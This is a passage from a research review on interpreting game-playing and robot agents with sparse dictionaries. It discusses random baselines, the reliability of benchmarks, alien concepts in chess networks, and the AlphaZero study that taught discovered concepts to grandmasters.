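In the board-game study by Karvonen and colleagues, dictionaries for trained networks also described where the pieces were far better than dictionaries for random networks did. Heap and colleagues caution that board games are very different from text, so a result in one doesn't settle the question for the other. Their explanation does suggest that the most doubtful features in an agent are those that describe its input. BT4 receives the position of every knight as input, and even an untrained copy might preserve that information, so a feature for "opponent's knight" is weaker evidence of learning than one for a check that wins a queen.

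### Dictionaries made partly of random numbers

Korznikov and colleagues instead fitted partly random dictionaries to trained language models. The table shows their results for one layer of Gemma 2 2B. The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses a single feature, where chance is 0.5. The editing score measures whether transferring features can change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others, such as its language.

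| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85.2% | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Directions kept close to a random start | 78.5% | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random directions, never trained | 57.0% | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder, never trained | 47.5% | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The dictionary whose directions stayed close to their random starting values also scored nearly as well on automatic naming as a fully trained one. Naming scores from an agent study therefore can't show that training found meaningful directions unless they are compared with scores from a dictionary like this.

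The result is less damaging than it looks, because features "close" to their random start could still lean strongly towards something meaningful. "Close" here means a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, which leaves a component of up to 0.6 free to point anywhere. In a layer of 2,304 numbers, two random directions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. Editing was clearly worse when the directions were completely random. Across all the models and designs, full training was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate dictionaries, not a verdict against the method.

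The editing test also uses training to select the features for each edit, and many features may contribute to the result. A successful edit then shows that some combination of features works, which is weak evidence that any one of them is named correctly. Steering a robot with a single feature avoids this problem, unless researchers searched through thousands of features to find one that worked.

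In one study's artificial data, where the true features were known, dictionaries mainly recovered the most common ones. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK did best but recovered only 43% of the 3,200. When all were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and BatchTopK recovered three features. This suggests that features for rare events, such as an object slipping from a robot's gripper, are among the least likely to appear in an agent's dictionary.

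### Can the scores tell a good dictionary from a bad one?

Researchers often choose a dictionary by its benchmark scores before they name its features. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked the main set of scores for language models by repeating each evaluation with different random choices, following scores during training, and using artificial data with known features.

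Two scores failed badly. Both measure what happens to classifiers when researchers remove the features most relevant to a concept. One version of each gave dictionaries worse ratings as training went on. One of the two scores, Spurious Correlation Removal, ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained ones. Researchers could easily copy this check for Sokoban or chess by building an artificial dictionary with one correct feature for each known property and discarding any score that does not rank it first.

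Other scores were steadier but couldn't separate similar dictionaries. Chanin trained four variants of one design, each from three random starts. Only seven of 34 measures showed a difference between variants that was clearly larger than the noise, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several others, a different variant scored best for each random start. The most reliable measure of feature quality used 113 classification datasets, up from five in an older version.

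All this evidence comes from language models and artificial data. Still, someone who fits two dictionaries to an agent once each and compares them can't know whether the better score is due to the method or the random start. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* chose the dictionary whose features looked best on inspection, which adds another round of selection before the features are named.

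### Dictionaries as a source of hypotheses

A dictionary can be useful without meeting all these standards. Peng and colleagues recommend dictionaries for finding concepts that researchers haven't listed in advance, such as an unknown bias in a model or an unexpected predictor of a health outcome. For this purpose, it doesn't matter much whether a feature is part of a unique, true decomposition. A concept found with only one of five dictionaries is still valuable if it passes an independent test. Researchers could also pool the concepts from several dictionaries, since Paulo and Belrose found that a single dictionary misses some interpretable features.

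The argument is reasonable, but it means that the evidence for a name has to come from the tests that follow. If most suggestions are wrong, checking them can take more work than the successful ones justify, especially when every check needs a robot. Random baselines are still relevant, because they would show whether a trained dictionary suggests more names that survive testing than the same number of random directions does.

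*Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines for steering language models, contrary to earlier findings. It treats a dictionary as a set of probes whose labels are not yet known. This is a helpful way to think about naming, because each label still needs evidence even if the probe works well.

### What a study of an agent should report

The basic control is to run the agent for whole episodes with the dictionary's reconstructions in place of its activations, and check whether its behaviour survives. Studies of robot policies and of the Heist agent have done this, but those of Ms. Pacman and BT4 report no such result. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026), which studies robot policies, held out 5% of the activations and excluded from its comparison any task whose dictionary explained less than 80% of their variance. This catches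 poor dictionaries with little computation, but the OpenVLA results showed that it doesn't establish whether the agent's behaviour survives.

| Control | What to report |
|---|---|
| Selection | Features searched, names tried, and how many passed before and after confirmation |
| Typical features | A random sample, including those nobody could name |
| Accuracy of the name | Precision and recall on new runs, with the base rate |
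| Sensitivity | Activity on newly made cases, including near misses |
| Use by the agent | Effects of graded edits, compared with equally large edits in other directions |
| Random comparisons | The same naming procedure on random directions and an untrained network |
| Repeatability | Names and effects after refitting from several random starts |

Published studies most often leave out sensitivity tests on newly made cases, control edits of equal size, untrained networks and refits, though each of the last three appears in at least one study. Jin and colleagues compared edits of equal size and refitted their dictionaries. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* has the most complete set of naming controls so far, using new runs, random directions, shuffled labels, an untrained policy and a second dictionary. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*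 measured precision and recall on held-out decisions. More commonly, researchers show a few well-chosen features and either don't edit them or compare the edits only with edits to random features, which may be inactive.

Researchers need far fewer robot runs if they do the other tests first. Suppose every feature needs one removal and three control edits, with 50 robot runs for each of the four. Testing all 16,384 features would take about 3.3 million runs. If researchers first check the names on separate recordings and refit the dictionary, and 20 features pass, the robot tests take 4,000 runs.

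## Can a dictionary reveal a concept that humans lack?

Most dictionaries, including those for the chess engine Leela, contain features that nobody has managed to name. An unnamed feature might represent something that the network has learned and people have never thought of. It might also mix two familiar concepts, or be an accident of the fitting that a different random start would not repeat. *Interpreto* (2025), which presents a software library for explaining language models, lists this among the field's open problems. Researchers cannot tell whether a concept is uninterpretable because of a bad model, a bad set of concepts or a bad interpretation.

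People can also lack a concept to different degrees. A chess player who has never heard the word "fork" can still understand "one piece attacks two others at once", so not knowing a word doesn't always mean lacking the concept. Other concepts may be hard to describe but possible to learn from examples. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reserves the term "alien concepts" for concepts that a machine uses but nobody can effectively translate into human terms. It argues that interpretability depends on the conjecture that neural networks have few or no alien concepts that matter.

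In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) take seriously the possibility that trained models use properties that no language can describe. Part of their argument is mathematical. The possible properties of an idealised internal state outnumber all finite descriptions, so most of them can't be described in any language. But the same is true of the possible properties of a temperature, and nobody thinks a thermostat uses the indescribable ones, so the mathematics doesn't show that models use them either. Pierucci and colleagues accept that only experiments can settle whether they do.

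### Unknown to the researcher or unknown to everyone?

The case for using dictionaries to discover unknown concepts depends on a weaker sense of "unknown". Peng and colleagues call a concept unknown if the researcher could not have specified it in advance, even if it is familiar once revealed.

In one main example, researchers studied what makes people engage with news headlines. They fitted a dictionary to numerical representations of the headlines, selected the features that best predicted engagement, and had a language model describe each one. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models or asking a language model directly, and people rated the hypotheses as more helpful. In another example, a language model was writing a rhyming couplet, and a feature for "rabbit" became active before the model had begun the line that would end in that word. The feature revealed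 that the model had planned the rhyme, but the concept it represented was already familiar to people.

Researchers can then test each hypothesis without the dictionary. But Peng and colleagues define a concept by its natural-language description, so a feature that no one can describe never becomes a hypothesis. The procedure therefore discards any feature that might be new to everyone.

Pierucci and colleagues make a similar objection to interpretability research as a whole, arguing that methods based on human labels mostly find concepts that people and models share. Fitting a dictionary requires no labels, but naming its features by inspection reintroduces the bias toward shared concepts. Pierucci and colleagues recommend separating the task of locating a representation from that of interpreting it. Without knowing what a feature means, researchers can number it, record when it is active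 and measure what happens when they change it. Refits and control edits of equal size work just as well on unnamed features.

A familiar name can also hide how unfamiliar a feature is. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) warns that a language model may give a fluent name to a statistical pattern that no person would recognise as a concept. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose new words as a remedy. They would label a neuron that tracks the sentiment of reviews "sentiment-M" (M for machine), as a reminder that what it tracks probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out yet. They also taught a language model new words for use in prompts, which isn't possible with an agent whose only input is boards or images.

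### How far do a chess network's concepts diverge from ours?

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) looked for six strategic concepts in a transformer that plays at grandmaster level without search. The concepts included knight outposts, which are squares where enemy pawns cannot easily drive a knight away, and control of the centre. The researchers trained three kinds of probe on four of the network's 18 layers, using expert-labelled positions.

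The best probes identified most of the concepts with 80–85% accuracy in the early layers, but typically with 50–65% accuracy by layer 15. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the deeper layers, which produce the strong play, drift towards "alien representations".

A simpler explanation is that the network no longer needs the concepts by then. Its last layers produce a move, and they can drop a fact about the centre once it has influenced the choice. The probes may also be the cause. One received the activations for every part of the input, so it had at least as much information as the others, but it still scored about 20 percentage points below the best probe on ordinary chess positions. This suggests that it had too few examples to learn from.

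*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* found a different pattern in the late layers of another chess network. It measured how the moves favoured at each layer would affect 93 quantities from the chess engine Stockfish, such as bonuses for passed pawns. These effects were fairly constant across the middle layers, then rose or fell smoothly towards the output. Favoured moves are only indirect evidence of what a layer represents, but these smooth changes don't suggest that the network stops using familiar considerations.

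#### Shuffled starting positions

Lomasov and colleagues also tested the probes on Chess960, a variant that starts with the back-row pieces shuffled, which makes memorised openings useless. Players rated above 2200 labelled 240 positions, 40 for each concept. The table shows the accuracy of the best kind of probe after training on ordinary chess.

| Concept | Ordinary chess | Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
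| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% |
| Advancing pawns on the king's side | 84.6% | 75.8% |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% |
| Advancing pawns on the queen's side | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% |
| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% |

In the paper's own results, accuracy fell by 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points across all three kinds of probe. The average drop was 7.6 points, smaller than the 10–20% the paper describes. The probes in the table still did well on positions unlike any they had trained on, so at least part of what they had learned was general.

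Lomasov and colleagues take the drop as evidence that the network memorises patterns instead of understanding concepts. But a probe can also fail because it picked up incidental details of its training positions, such as where the king usually stands, and those details changed. The network's play is better evidence, since its rating falls from 2750 in ordinary chess to nearer amateur level in Chess960. What it has learned clearly depends on familiar setups, which isn't the same as having concepts that people lack. To find out what the late layers contain, researchers would have to search them without a list of concepts, and would need a way to judge what they found.

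### Finding one concept at a time

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero for concepts that chess players lack and tried to teach them to grandmasters. This is the fullest attempt so far to find such concepts. A revised version of the paper appeared in 2025 as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

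AlphaZero combines its network with a search through possible continuations. From one search, the researchers took the continuation that AlphaZero preferred and a worse one. They recorded the activations after each move t, written z_t⁺ for the better continuation and z_t⁻ for the worse. They then looked for a vector v that makes this sum as small as possible:

|v₁| + |v₂| + … + |v_d|

while meeting this condition at every move:

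v · z_t⁺ ≥ v · z_t⁻

The condition requires the concept to be at least as strong in the better continuation. Minimising the sum keeps most of the numbers in v at zero. "Sparse" here means that the vector uses few of the layer's numbers, whereas in a dictionary it means that few features are active at once. Because the problem is convex, a solver can find a vector with the smallest possible sum from any starting point.

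A vector of zeros would satisfy the condition as written, so in practice the two sides have to differ by some minimum amount. For example, suppose this minimum is 1, and the activations after one move are (2, 5, 1) and (2, 1, 0). They differ by (0, 4, 1). The solution whose entries have the smallest total absolute value is v = (0, 0.25, 0), because the second number differs most. Further moves add conditions and may require v to use other numbers too.

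The researchers added conditions from worse continuations that branched off later. They reversed the inequality for plans that avoid something and ignored pairs of continuations that AlphaZero rated about equally. To favour advanced ideas, they used positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves.

Even so, one of the layers Schut and colleagues searched has 16,384 numbers, and a single plan yields far fewer conditions. Many vectors could satisfy these conditions, including some that fit only one position, so the researchers put the candidates through two filters.

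#### Can another network learn it?

The first filter tests whether a concept is teachable. For each vector, the researchers collected other positions where the same inequalities held, which they called prototypes. Their student was the most recent earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version's preferred move on fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained the student to imitate the final version on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest.

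Any lessons from a stronger player might help, so they trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The students taught with prototypes improved more on unseen prototypes, which suggests that the positions selected with the vector had something in common. But these students also improved more on random positions, so the prototypes were better teaching material in general, and not all of the improvement was specific to the concept. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

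#### Is it missing from human games?

The second filter estimates novelty. The researchers ran positions from grandmaster games and from AlphaZero's games through AlphaZero's network, and calculated the main directions in which each set of activations varies. They then tried to rebuild v from each set of directions:

novelty = (error using human games) − (error using AlphaZero's games)

Suppose v is (0, 1) and we use one direction from each set, (1, 0) from the human set and (0.6, 0.8) from AlphaZero's. The human direction can't reconstruct any of v, so its squared error is 1. AlphaZero's direction leaves a squared error of 0.36, so the novelty score is 0.64. The researchers kept a vector only if AlphaZero's directions reconstructed it better than the human ones for every number of directions tried. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, leaving about 1.7% of the original number.

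The score shows that a vector fits positions from AlphaZero's games better than positions from human games, but not that people lack the concept. Grandmasters may know an idea but avoid it because it is risky against a human opponent. The test also favours AlphaZero because the vectors came from its games. Fitting vectors for well-known concepts in the same way and scoring them would show how large this advantage is.

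Schut and colleagues also offer some general evidence that AlphaZero's games contain new concepts. In layer 19, activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions and those from human games spanned 7,857, although the input boards spanned about the same number (728 and 730). However, new combinations of familiar features can also produce this kind of difference. Suppose the input records whether A is present and whether B is present, and the layer also records whether they occur together. Games with only A or only B span two directions in both the input and the layer. Adding games with both raises the number to three in the layer but leaves it at two in the input.

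### Four grandmasters

The researchers then tested the surviving concepts on four grandmasters, all current or former world champions in some form of the game. Each grandmaster first solved about four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts to them. According to the 2023 preprint, they worked at home, with two hours for each test and one hour to study the solutions, and a correct move with the wrong reasoning counted as wrong.

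| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The advanced pawn weakened Black's king enough for White to give up the queen for a bishop and a knight several moves later, a sacrifice that would lose if the pawn were not on h6.

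Chess players already know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens. Schut and colleagues say the plan is new in how it combines these ideas. They admit that it isn't clear exactly what the concept's puzzles have in common. The grandmaster who studied the concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

#### Did the players learn the concepts?

All four players improved, but the numbers are small. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. If rises and falls were equally likely, eight or more of the ten changes would be rises about 5.5% of the time. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but the standard error calculated from its counts is at least 0.32.

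A more basic problem is that players could have scored better without grasping any particular concept. A puzzle counted as solved if the player found AlphaZero's move, so players could learn from the solutions to distrust the natural move and look for a quiet, strange one. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that players at this level already look for such moves. Hewitt and colleagues overstate the evidence when they cite the study as showing that the concepts were alien but learnable.

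The student networks had a control group that learned from random positions, but the grandmasters had none. A better experiment would teach each player only some of the concepts, chosen at random, and test them on all of them:

| What the players learned | Taught concepts | Untaught concepts |
|---|---|---|
| The concepts themselves | Scores rise | Scores stay the same |
| AlphaZero's general style | Scores rise | Scores rise about as much |
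| How to do the test | Scores rise | Scores rise as much, even without any solutions to study |

A second test before the lessons would also show whether scores were already rising. Research on Go shows why this matters. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly different parts of the board depend on one another in professional games since 1980. This measure peaked in the years after the program AlphaGo beat a top player in 2016, but it had been rising since about 2008. Someone who compared only the years before and after AlphaGo would have credited the program with the whole change.

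A controlled experiment would need many more puzzles than the 103 that the four grandmasters attempted in total. Suppose players solved 47% of puzzles on taught concepts and 36% on untaught ones, so that about half of the original gain was general. Detecting that difference with 80% probability would take about 310 puzzles of each kind, even if every answer were independent. World champions may be the best people to learn such concepts, but it would be easier to recruit enough strong players from further down the rankings.

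### Applying the filters to dictionary features

Schut and colleagues' method produces one vector at a time, not a dictionary. The vectors don't have to reconstruct the network's activations, so the method doesn't measure how much of a layer they account for. If a plan relies on two concepts, the method still produces a single vector, which may mix them. A dictionary might separate them, because its features must also account for many other positions.

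The filters would also work on dictionary features, because they require only a direction and a set of examples. The novelty filter could use a feature's direction, and the teachability filter could use the positions where the feature is most active, with the engine's own moves as the answers. For this use, the dictionary's training data should include positions from the engine's games against itself. Lin and colleagues fitted their dictionary to human games, which probably leave out some of the positions where an unfamiliar concept would matter.

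A feature that mixes two concepts could still pass the teachability filter, because a student could learn both. To detect this, researchers could divide the feature's positions into groups that look different, teach the student with one group and test it on the others. If the feature mixes forks with blocked pawns, lessons on forks shouldn't help with blocked pawns any more than unrelated lessons do. If it represents one unfamiliar concept, the lessons should carry over. Refitting the dictionary from different random starts would help identify features that appear only because of one particular start.

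The teachability filter would also reject some genuine concepts. A concept passes only if learning it changes which move the student prefers, so a feature that describes the board without favouring a particular move would fail. Researchers could test such a feature by showing people examples of when it is active, then asking them to predict whether it is active in new positions. The same test would suit a robot policy, with people watching recordings and predicting when the feature will switch on. Programs that describe a feature as a combination of known motifs could provide a baseline, since a feature that such a program predicts well is probably not new.

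People could test only a small selection of a dictionary's features. Lin and colleagues' dictionary has 491,520, and about 8,600 would remain if the two filters removed the same shares of them as they did of AlphaZero's vectors. Testing each with four puzzles before the lessons and four after would take nearly 69,000 puzzles, so student networks would have to do most of the testing. Student networks could also help explain why grandmasters fail to learn a feature, which could be either a concept beyond human understanding or meaningless. If a student network learned it, that would show that the feature isn't meaningless, though the grandmasters might just need more than an hour.
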